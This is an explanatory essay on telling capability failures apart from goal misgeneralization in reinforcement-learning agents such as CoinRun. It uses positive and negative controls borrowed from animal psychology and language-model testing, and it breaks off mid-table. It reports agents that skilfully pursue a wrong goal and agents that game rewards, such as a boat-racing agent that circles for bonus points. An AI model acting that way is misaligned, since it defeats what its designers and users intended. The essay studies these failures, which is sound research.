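# Positive controls for competence before a wrong goal is attributed to an agent

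## What a positive control is and why ignoring an object is ambiguous

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a two-dimensional level to collect a single coin. Researchers at OpenAI designed it to measure how well game-playing neural networks handle levels they have never seen. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) describe the rules in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left, and the coin is at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles stand between them, and hitting one kills the character immediately. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the supply of new levels is practically endless.

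The agent is the network that plays the game. It learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which choices that lead to reward become more likely. At each time step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on the character and picks a move. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a second version of the game, which later experimenters mostly modified. Its hazards are stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and deadly chasms.

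Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents still dodged hazards but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a web page of videos from a team at DeepMind, documents the same behaviour. The agent heads for the end and has earned nothing when time runs out.

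Running past a coin doesn't establish that the agent has the wrong goal. It may well have learned to get to the end of the level, where the coin only happened to be. But it may instead have failed to recognise the coin, which is a different problem from not pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues raise this possibility when they introduce the example, remarking that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position.

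### Four explanations for the same behaviour

To say that an agent detects the coin means, here, that its internal activity differs between a picture with the coin and the same picture without it, in a way that its choice of moves could draw on. With that in hand, at least four things could explain the neglect:

- The agent does not detect the coin at all.
- The agent detects the coin only in its usual place, at the right-hand end beside a wall.
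- The agent detects the coin but cannot get to it.
- The agent detects the coin, could get to it, and does not pursue it.

Only the last explanation concerns goals.

The other explanations deserve to be taken fairly seriously, judging by what Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding RL Vision* when they looked inside a network they had trained on the original version of the game. In that version, the character is always in the middle of the picture and the coin is always to its right, so a coin in the left half of the picture is new to the network. A small square in the top left corner shows the character's speed, and the same internal signal that responded strongly to coins also responded to that square when the character ran right at full speed. What the signal means to the rest of the network therefore seems to depend on where in the picture it arises. Hilton and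 colleagues also found that the network once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. For one time step, its estimate of its chance of success jumped from 95% to 98%. This is only one incident, but it is consistent with a detector that relies partly on the wall.

The agent may also have been unable to reach the coin. Langosco and colleagues always placed it in accessible spots, but that guarantees only that a skilled player could reach it. Training had rewarded running right, and a coin on a ledge above and behind the character may require moves the agent had hardly practised. Their networks also had no memory, so once the coin scrolled out of view, the agent retained no information about it.

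An agent's skill at dodging saws and enemies is evidence that it detects hazards, but little evidence that it detects a coin halfway along the level. Hilton and colleagues edited their network's weights to remove the internal signal for saws, then tested the original and edited networks on 10,000 levels each. Deaths by saw rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while deaths from other causes hardly changed. The edit only partly blinded the network to saws, since the unedited network died on them in about 32% of levels when they were fully invisible. Still, the result shows that a network can lose some of its ability to detect one kind of object and keep the rest of its skills. Someone who watched the edited agent run into saws without knowing about the edit might have concluded that it no longer minded them.

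Definitions of intention can run into the same ambiguity. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing whether a machine intended an outcome by asking whether it would have behaved differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway. The CoinRun agent would still go to the end of the level if the coin were guaranteed, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent that could not detect the coin would behave the same way and get the same result.

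The second explanation on the list is ambiguous. If a network has only ever treated coins beside walls as coins, we could say that it can't recognise coins elsewhere or that it pursues only coins beside walls. Behaviour alone may not settle which description is better. The first and third explanations don't have this problem.

### Positive and negative controls

Laboratory scientists routinely face this kind of ambiguity, and they handle it by running extra conditions whose results they already know. For example, a PCR test for the coronavirus copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to measure. If a patient's sample gives no signal, the patient may not have the virus, or the reagents may have gone bad and would miss the virus even if it were there.

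The test kit that the US public health agency describes (CDC, 2021) therefore includes a positive control, a harmless material that should test positive every time. If it gives no signal, a patient's negative result is uninformative. Laboratories also run the test on pure water as a negative control, where a signal would point to contamination. The kit also tests for a human gene in the patient's sample to check the sample itself. The positive control can't check this because it doesn't come from the swab. A positive control checks only the steps it shares with the test. Similarly, an agent that takes a coin in one place has shown only that it can detect and reach a coin there.

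A positive control applies a treatment that is known to produce the expected outcome, and so verifies that the experiment works (Schneider, 2025, *The controls that got out of control*). Usage varies a good deal between fields. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) collects several incompatible uses of "negative control" and proposes exact definitions instead. In these definitions, $Y_i(w)$ is the outcome that subject $i$ would show under condition $w$. A condition is a null control if prior knowledge implies that $Y_i(w) = 0$, and a non-null control if it implies that $Y_i(w) \neq 0$. The water is therefore a null control, and the harmless positive material is a non-null control.

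In tests on agents, a *positive control* is a condition in which a competent subject should succeed, so that its failure elsewhere can be interpreted. A *negative control* is a condition in which the effect should be absent, and it measures what happens by chance or for other reasons. In CoinRun, the negative control does not give zero, because an agent running right will sometimes touch a coin it cannot see. Experimenters can make the coin invisible and measure how often this happens. The result is the *accidental-contact baseline*, the rate at which an agent would touch an object that it cannot see or completely ignores. Without this baseline, experimenters cannot tell whether an agent that picks up a few of the moved coins is pursuing them a little or not at all.

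When a positive control fails, Schneider advises suspecting the set-up first. With an agent, that means not yet judging its goals, because the agent may lack the ability, or the control may have given it no reason to use the ability.

### Competence, goals and three kinds of test

*Competence* is what an agent is able to do, including perceiving an object and reaching it. *Performance* is what it does on a given occasion, which also depends on attention, motivation and the demands of the task. Good performance usually implies competence, but poor performance is much weaker evidence of incompetence, because a test may require things besides the ability under study. Psychologists call such a requirement an *auxiliary task demand*.

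*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a test in which an experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows a dog the empty container. Dogs do badly at finding the treat, and early studies concluded that they cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted them, so they tracked it instead of the treat. Studies with other measures now suggest that dogs do understand that hidden objects persist. Voudouris and colleagues see the same risk in tests of language models, which can fail at sums with long numbers because the software feeds them text in multi-character chunks. Their arithmetic improves greatly when this chunking problem is reduced.

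Researchers distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new setting. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for. In a *capability failure*, it does badly because its skills no longer work. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the paper behind the DeepMind videos, produced both in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully despite mounting penalties, which they classed as goal misgeneralization.

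The flipped picture is an example of faulty perception, and so is the example Langosco and colleagues chose for their conference slides, where a change in the picture's contrast makes the CoinRun agent fail. Both teams therefore count *general* trouble with seeing as a capability failure. An agent that sees everything except the moved coin is harder to classify, because it looks just as skilled as one with the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues address this case with a stated requirement that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting before anyone speaks of goal misgeneralization. A positive control is a way to check that requirement.

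Experimenters can run three basic tests on an agent that ignores an object. In a *choice test*, the object of interest and an alternative are both available. The moved-coin test is a choice test because the agent can still run to the end of the level. In a *single-object test*, only the object of interest is available. In a *needed-object test*, the agent must reach the object to get something it is already known to pursue. For example, touching the coin could open a gate to the end of the level.

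In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then tested them in mazes with two objects. They ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and counted which object it reached first and how often it reached neither. Shape affected the agents' choices more than colour did, and black attracted them least of any feature. Brown and Young use these choices to score how much an agent values each feature, but they also attribute the effect of shape to the way this type of network processes images. A low score for black could partly mean that black is hard for the network to detect.

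### Different repairs, different risks

If an agent has the wrong goal, the natural repair is to train it on situations where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this by scattering coins at random in some of the training levels, and it helped. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, automate the search for such situations. Their measure is regret, the shortfall between what an agent $\pi$ earns on a level $\theta$ and what the best possible agent would earn there:

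$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the average reward, with later rewards counting for less. An adversary keeps choosing levels with high regret. If a mouse in a maze always runs to the corner where the cheese usually lies, the adversary chooses levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

Regret depends only on reward, so a mouse that cannot recognise cheese away from the corner has the same regret as one that recognises it and runs past. Training with moved cheese, or moved coins, could repair either fault, so when scattered coins fix a CoinRun agent, we can't tell from the success which fault it had.

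In other cases, a perception error and a wrong goal need different repairs. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that operated a robot arm and had to put a cube through the square opening of a shape sorter. It mistook the rectangular opening for the square one and kept pushing the cube at it with increasing force, until the arm went into a protective stop. The agent was trying to use the square opening, though someone who saw only the arm might think it was aiming for the rectangular one. It needed to perceive the scene more accurately, and stronger rewards for using the square opening would not help because it already believed it was doing so. Conversely, better vision would not help a CoinRun agent that already detects the coin but heads for the end of the level.

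The risks differ as well. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with a wrong goal can use all its skill to reach very bad outcomes, whereas an incapable agent risks only accidents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite an older pair of labels for this, "malign" and "benign" failures. The sphere experiment gives the argument some support, because following the misleading partner earned the agent a large negative score, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. But "benign" understates the danger of some perceptual faults. The robot arm pressed harder each time until its safety stop cut in, and a competent agent with one blind spot can do a lot of damage before anyone notices the blind spot.

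## Ability and behaviour in linguistics and animal psychology

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is what they do with it. Most English speakers get lost in the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", although it breaks no rule of English grammar. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. The sentence puts "the cat that the dog chased" inside "The mouse that the cat caught escaped", and both are easy to follow on their own.

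On the usual account, speakers who fail to understand the sentence about the mouse know the rules but run out of working memory. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) presents this account with a similar example, and contrasts these speakers with English speakers who fail to understand a Mandarin sentence because they don't know the language. The two failures look alike from outside, but a change of conditions can tell them apart. An English speaker with a pencil and an extra minute can work out what happened to the mouse, but still can't understand the Mandarin.

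Competence in Chomsky's sense is knowledge of a language, so bad hearing would count as a limit on performance. A game-playing agent's competence is broader because it includes seeing the coin and getting to it.

### Testing animals under varied conditions

Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have a harder job than linguists because they can't ask their subjects what went wrong. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, describes rats that had learned to run a maze for bran mash, which they prefer to sunflower seeds. After a switch to seeds, they did worse than rats that had only ever had seeds, which suggests that rats learn what reward to expect and react when it falls short. In a similar experiment, goldfish struck a target to get worms. Fish that got 40 worms responded faster than fish that got four, but fish switched from 40 worms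 to four kept responding as fast as before.

Goldfish may anticipate rewards even though they don't show the effect, since rats don't always show it either. The effect can disappear in rats that are not very hungry, or when a long time passes between the large reward and the small one. Bitterman points out that the goldfish result is informative only if the two species were tested in equivalent conditions, and nobody knows how to make a fish and a rat equally hungry or how to compare a worm with a food pellet.

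Bitterman's solution is *systematic variation*. Since experimenters can't equate conditions across species, they vary them within a species and see whether the result changes. For example, rats that found food on a random half of their training runs typically keep running longer after the food stops than rats that found it every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, show the opposite pattern. To check whether hunger was responsible, experimenters kept some of the fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. Both groups showed the opposite pattern, so hunger probably doesn't explain the difference between the species. Experimenters can vary the attractiveness of the reward, the effort of responding and the demands on the senses in the same way. Researchers still use the method to weigh rival explanations, and Abramson (2023) teaches it to students in *Research Methods in Comparative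 Psychology*.

The method can require too many experiments to run in full. Five variables with three settings each make $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and Bitterman accepts that experimenters will usually have to sample them and may miss the one that matters. The method also needs an effect that appears dependably in at least one species. Rats with a lot of extra practice at choosing between two stimuli sometimes learn the reversed choice more easily than rats without it. Because even in rats this effect fails to appear more often than not, the test is a poor positive control, and Bitterman attaches little significance to two experiments in which fish failed to show it.

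Bitterman had earlier used the term *contextual variables* for factors such as hunger, the attractiveness of the reward, and the sensory and motor demands of a task. Euan Macphail took the idea much further in 1985, proposing as a "null hypothesis" that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. If one species solves a problem and another does not, the cause may be a difference in motivation or eyesight.

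Some of Bitterman's results fit this view fairly well. Bitterman classified animals' learning on certain tasks as "ratlike" or "fishlike". As Macphail (1987) recounts, turtles were ratlike when choosing between places and fishlike when choosing between visual stimuli, and pigeons switched in the same way on one of the two tasks. Bitterman took the results as a sign that new ways of learning had evolved. But an animal's category could change with the type of problem, which is at least a reason for caution about treating one failure as a fact about the species.

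Macphail's full claim drew heavy criticism. *Arthropod Intelligence?*, an article on the abilities of jumping spiders, cites later evidence against it: primates, unlike pigeons, learn visual categories faster when attending to a single feature is enough to sort them. The weaker claim, that contextual variables explain many apparent differences between species, has much more support. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, the editorial to a collection of papers revisiting Macphail, reports that most of the contributors accept it.

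### How pigeons came to pass a matching test

Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a case in which researchers found the contextual variables responsible for a failure. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and earns food by choosing a circle over a vertical line. It could succeed by learning a general rule, "choose the one that matches", or by memorising the right response to each display. To tell which it has done, experimenters switch to stimuli that are new to the task. An animal with the general rule should do well almost at once, while one that has memorised displays has to start again. Chimpanzees and monkeys did well with the new stimuli. Early studies of pigeons found weak evidence of a general rule or none.

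Then one study varied how many times the pigeons had to peck the sample before the two options appeared. Birds that had to peck it once or not at all failed with new stimuli. Birds that had to peck it 10 or 20 times succeeded, and with 20 pecks they did as well as they had with the training stimuli. A second team required 20 pecks and was surprised when its pigeons failed anyway. The team noticed that it had trained its birds with two stimuli, whereas the earlier study had used three. The number of possible displays is the number of samples, times the number of wrong options for each, times the two possible positions of the right answer:

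$$2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$$

Four displays are easy enough to memorise, but 12 are much harder. New pigeons trained with three stimuli and 20 pecks did as well as monkeys. Like the monkeys, they failed a test in which both new stimuli were shapes.

This is good evidence that pigeons can learn the general rule, but not that the earlier birds had learned it and didn't use it, because the two changes affected training as well as testing. Similarly, a neural network that succeeds after further training may not have had the ability beforehand.

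### Machines that fail a test

Firestone argues that comparisons between humans and machines need the same care, and begins with two cases from psychology that turned out differently. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and to drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they know nothing about gravity. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language.

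Firestone's machine examples mostly concern networks that label pictures. Some of these networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks can only output labels from a fixed list that doesn't include "a meaningless pattern", which helps explain these bizarre-looking answers. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the network's labels, the participants' choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict.

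Other pictures fool networks through changes too small for people to see. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still make them mistake a cat for a dog. The altered cat had visibly doglike features, and people who saw it briefly also took it for a dog. Part of the original difference between people and networks therefore came from the eye.

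One difference between people and image networks survived this kind of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, which people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone can find no superficial explanation for this, since the answers were just "same" and "different", the pictures were simple, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. The result applies to one family of image networks from the late 2010s.

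Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because experimenters can give the same trained model an easier and a harder test of one ability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Experimenters can read these probabilities directly, or they can ask the model a question and look at how it answers. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared easier and harder forms of four tasks:

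| Ability | Task | Easier form | Harder form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of a fixed set of answers | Have the model write the answer |
| Reflective reasoning | Solve a puzzle that has a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one | Have the model write the answer |
| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Read the probability of the right word after the passage | Ask which word is likely to come next, then read the probability of the right word |
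| Grammar | Tell a correct sentence from a nearly identical incorrect one | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct, and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" |

In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer. The harder forms of the four tasks add auxiliary demands. Besides having the ability under study, the model has to produce an exact answer or understand a question about language.

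Hu and Frank tested 13 models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. They called the difference between the two forms the *demand gap*. If $p_e$ is the share of correct answers on the easier form and $p_h$ the share on the harder form, the gap is

$$\ln\frac{p_e}{1-p_e} - \ln\frac{p_h}{1-p_h}$$

With invented numbers, a small model that scores 60% and 20% has a log-odds gap of about 1.8, and a larger one that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of about 0.8. For word prediction, Hu and Frank subtracted one log probability from the other.

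The gap tended to shrink as models grew in all four tasks. The trend was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. But in the Pythia family the gap stayed roughly flat on three of the four tasks, perhaps because those models were trained on far less text. The OLMo family showed no clear change on grammar, where both it and Pythia hardly beat chance on the harder form at any size.

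Training had a similar effect to model size. Hu and Frank tested one 7-billion-parameter model on analogies and word prediction at 10 points during its training. Both abilities appeared earlier on the easier forms of the tests than on the harder ones. Someone who used only the harder forms would have concluded that the abilities emerged later than they did, much as psychologists can when a test is too demanding for young children.

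On the reflective puzzles, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. The smaller ones slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred odd answers to both. The easier form of the test didn't offer the odd answers, so a small model could pass it without solving the puzzle.

These results date from 2024 and concern models that had only learned to predict text. Today's leading models are far more capable and often reason at length before they answer, so a test can now also hide an ability by limiting that reasoning. The updated version of *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a 2025 experiment with a model that can take more or fewer internal steps before it answers. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence by naming what was too big when someone tried to put glow sticks in jars and needed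 larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few steps, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. In another 2025 experiment, a model did better on difficult mathematics and science questions when it could write out more reasoning. A failure under a tight limit on reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### Denying an ability and inferring a preference

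All these researchers want to avoid denying an ability because of a failure that has another cause, such as a lack of motivation. In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal and see whether it uses its reflection to find and remove the mark. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may recognise itself but have no wish to remove the mark.

Someone who suspects an agent of having the wrong goal has the reverse problem, because they want to know about the agent's motivation and a lack of ability might mislead them. The mouthbreeder experimenters varied hunger to check that it didn't account for a difference in learning. Experimenters studying the CoinRun agent need to vary how easy the coin is to see and reach, to check that a lack of ability doesn't account for its neglect of the coin.

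This reversal also changes which assumption is cautious. In comparative psychology, caution usually means allowing that an animal may have an ability it has failed to show. But the more readily we assume the CoinRun agent can get the coin, the more readily we will conclude that it has the wrong goal when it runs past the coin. Caution about goals therefore means allowing that the agent may lack the ability until a positive control shows otherwise. The same issue arises in a dispute over chimpanzees' food choices, and some experimenters who study goal-directedness in language models now measure ability first.

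### Can any failure be explained away?

The weakness of distinguishing competence from performance is that if hunger, inattention or some unknown quirk can excuse any failure, nobody can show that a subject lacks an ability. Bitterman raised this problem in 1965 when he asked whether experimenters could ever rule out a hidden contextual variable. Macphail acknowledged that there is "no finite catalogue" of such variables. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a largely sympathetic assessment, accepts that it may be impossible to show that Macphail's hypothesis is false. The same problem arises in arguments about goals, because anyone who insists that an agent really wants the coin can always suppose that an undiscovered flaw in its vision is stopping it from getting there.

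Anyone who blames a failure on an interfering factor should name that factor and then remove it. The pigeon researchers named two factors and changed them, and pigeons succeeded where they had previously failed. Nim's researchers removed the need for speech, but he still failed. Someone who still believes that chimpanzees can learn a human language now has to propose and test a different obstacle. Firestone concedes that a more accommodating test might yet succeed, but fewer possible obstacles remain each time one is ruled out.

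Some excuses for a failure deserve to be taken more seriously than others. Colombo and Scarf note that few people would blame a species' failure on a small difference in the size of the stimuli, but that an apparatus that stops an animal from taking in the stimulus properly is a serious explanation. If a game-playing agent sees only a small picture, a coin that is hard to make out is also a serious explanation for its failure.

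Neural networks make this reply easier to carry out. Experimenters can copy a trained network and test the copies in hundreds of conditions. As long as learning is switched off, no test affects the next. Brown and Young's maze experiment involves 27,600 runs per agent, which would be hard to do with a goldfish.

Researchers can also look for the interfering factor inside the network, which Millière and Rathkopf recommend as the most direct method. One of their examples is a network that learns clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Nanda and colleagues found that such a network can already contain a general method for the sums while memorised answers still interfere with its results on new ones. Its scores improve when further training removes the memorised answers.

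A positive control for competence works only if people agree beforehand on which ability they are testing. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns that people can understand a competence in different ways and then mistake a disagreement about definitions for one about facts. Suppose an agent recognises coins only beside walls. People may disagree about whether it "can recognise coins", but they could still agree on whether it recognises a coin in the position where it ran past one.

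### Success by a shortcut

An agent can also succeed at a task without having the ability it is meant to test. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who does well in an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject. A model that had memorised a table of sums could answer many questions correctly without being able to add. Testing it on sums outside the table would reveal this.

The pigeon studies had this problem too. In one, birds that had learned to match red and green did reasonably well when the colours changed to yellow and blue. This was weak evidence that they had learned the general rule, because pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green.

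Reinforcement learning agents sometimes learn shortcuts. Buckner describes an agent in a boat-racing game that drove in tight circles, repeatedly collecting bonus items, and never finished the race. Another learned to move a simulated cheetah forward by flopping along on the animal's back. Critics take such cases as evidence that the networks don't really understand their tasks.

Buckner's main point, however, is that people do the same when a game rewards them for it. Players of *Fallout 4* have spent 12 hours at a stretch building and dismantling statues because each one earned a few points. Nobody concludes that these players have misunderstood the game, and the usual remedy is to change its rewards. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against treating every unfamiliar method as a shortcut. A network that adds numbers in a way no human would is still competent at addition if its method works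 on new sums.

A shortcut can also make a positive control misleading. An agent that could not see coins but always ran to the end of the level would collect every coin in the usual place, provided it survived the obstacles. Its success would not be evidence that it could recognise a coin. A better control puts the coin where an agent would rarely touch it by accident.

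## What different tests can prove about an ignored object

Langosco's and Shah's teams both separate goal misgeneralization from capability failure, but their definitions differ on how to classify an agent that skilfully does something else because it cannot see what it was meant to get.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little of its training reward in a new setting because it acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. They make "appears to optimise" exact with a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can describe a system by its mechanism or by its goals, and one description is often much more useful than the other. Newton's laws are more useful for a falling stone because they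 predict its curved path, which "it wants to reach the ground" does not. For a network that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights.

In this scheme, a *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* is a system described by the goal it optimises. Langosco and colleagues write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the path that a system takes, and work out how probable the path is under each kind of description:

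$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

The left sum runs over candidate reward functions $R$, and the right sum over candidate devices $d$. The $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities, or how plausible each candidate is before anyone has seen the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs if reward in the new setting is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over the system's paths.

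Langosco and colleagues tried this out on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate goals were to reach any one of the accessible squares or to reach the target, wherever it was. A candidate device chose each move from the kind of square in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. They then compared four kinds of path:

| Kind of path | Route | $-\log p_{\rm agt}$ | $-\log p_{\rm dev}$ | Probability of an agent |
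|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | Shortest path to the target in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual square, though the target has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves, unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the target in its new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

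A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. The last column starts with equal odds for "agent" and "device". The calculation separates skilful paths from unskilful ones very well.

This test cannot distinguish an agent that doesn't want the target from one that doesn't see it. Langosco and colleagues scripted the paths instead of taking them from a trained network, and their script for goal misgeneralization draws the shortest path to the usual square wherever the target is. A script for an agent that cannot see the target would be identical, so it would get the same score of 0.9999.

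That verdict is correct in one sense, because an agent that goes to the usual square does so whether or not it can see the target. But the calculation doesn't show whether the agent would go to the target if it could see it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments.

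Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting and that its behaviour fit some other goal. Behaviour fits a goal if it amounts to doing that task well, whether or not the model internally represents the goal or desires it. An agent that cannot see the target therefore has a capability failure. However, under their provisional test, a model is capable if a little retraining would make it good at the task, so an agent that had yet to learn to see the target could also pass.

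In one of their examples, an assistant books flights for a user called Alice by scoring each option on cost, number of stops and night travel. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, respectively. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which fit her past bookings equally well but favour expensive night flights. It detects cost and night travel but weights them wrongly. If it had no feature for night travel, it would still book some night flights, and no change to its weights would teach it to avoid them.

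Shah and colleagues also set three conditions for their examples:

- The model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting.
- It visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
- It does some non-trivial task almost perfectly there, so that we can attribute a goal to it.

This list doesn't require the agent's visible capabilities to involve the object it neglects, though in some of the examples they do. One agent keeps collecting shields after destroying the monsters they protect against, when it should be collecting apples. It still picks up some apples, so it is evidently able to collect them.

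The evidence of competence is weaker for the agent that followed a misleading partner around the coloured spheres. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent. Its inputs include its past reward, so in principle it could have noticed that it was losing points, but neither capability shows that it could use this signal to work out a better order in which to visit the spheres. They also reinterpret older results from image classification, including a network that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They list the capability here as "image feature detection", but a network that detects rulers may be unable to detect tumours.

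### What each test can show

In CoinRun, the other possible goal besides the coin is running right, which is hard to remove from a test because an agent that has learned to run right can do so on almost any level. The logic is easier to follow in a maze with a ball and a cube. Suppose that in a choice test, an agent goes to the ball and ignores the cube.

In a single-object test, the experimenter removes the ball. If the agent now goes to the cube, it can detect and reach the cube, at least when nothing competes with it. The trip also suggests that the agent values the cube, since agents rarely cross a maze for no reason. An agent that merely prefers balls will collect cubes once the balls run out, so this agent probably ignored the cube earlier because it preferred the ball, not because it was indifferent to the cube.

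If the agent ignores the lone cube, the test can't show whether it is unable to reach the cube or has no reason to. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find a similar confusion in scores of how strongly a system pursues a goal, which compare what the system does with the best it could do. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any other mouse. A stone that "craves" cheese also does as well as it can, because it can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a useful measure must separate being directed at a goal from being able to reach it, and they think estimating a system's abilities in controlled settings beforehand could help.

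In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a philosophical account on which a model can do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By "tries" they mean only that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task. Failures without trying don't count against the ability, so on this account too, an agent's staying away from a lone cube doesn't show that it can't reach it.

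Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural check for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when a relevant part of the task changes, and stay the same when only an irrelevant part changes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would also say 57 if the question were 24 + 34, so it wasn't adding. For the maze agent, we could move the cube and see whether the agent's path follows it, then recolour the walls and see whether the path stays the same.

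We can't use this check to judge the ability of an agent that cannot detect the cube. The agent's path never responds to the cube's position, so it never counts as trying. If we discard the runs in which it didn't try, none remain. Harding and Sharadin do advise caution when a model tries in only a narrow range of cases, and suggest that evidence from inside the model may help.

The needed-object test gives us a separate reason to expect the agent to try to reach the cube. The experimenter shuts the ball behind a gate that opens when the agent touches the cube, much as a key opens a door in some experiments with language models. The agent has already shown that it goes for balls, so it now has a reason to go to the cube even if it is indifferent to cubes themselves. Success shows that it can detect and reach the cube.

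Failure is still not conclusive, because the agent may not have learned that the cube opens the gate. Experimenters can tell a language model this. A game-playing network with learning switched off can't learn it, and retraining the network on cubes and gates may also teach it to detect cubes. It would probably be better to include gates in the original training and have a variety of other objects open them. The network may then treat an unfamiliar object near a gate as a possible key, though experimenters would have to check this with objects they know it can detect.

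### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers can illustrate how the tests combine. Suppose four hypotheses about the agent that ignored the cube start out equally likely. All four predict neglect in the choice test equally well, so that test leaves them equally likely. They assign different probabilities to the agent reaching the cube in the other tests. In this version of the needed-object test, the ball is out of sight behind the gate, so no rival is present.

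| Hypothesis | Chance of reaching the cube alone | Chance of reaching it when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Able, but prefers the rival | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Able and indifferent | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Unable | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Able only when no rival is present | 0.95 | 0.95 |

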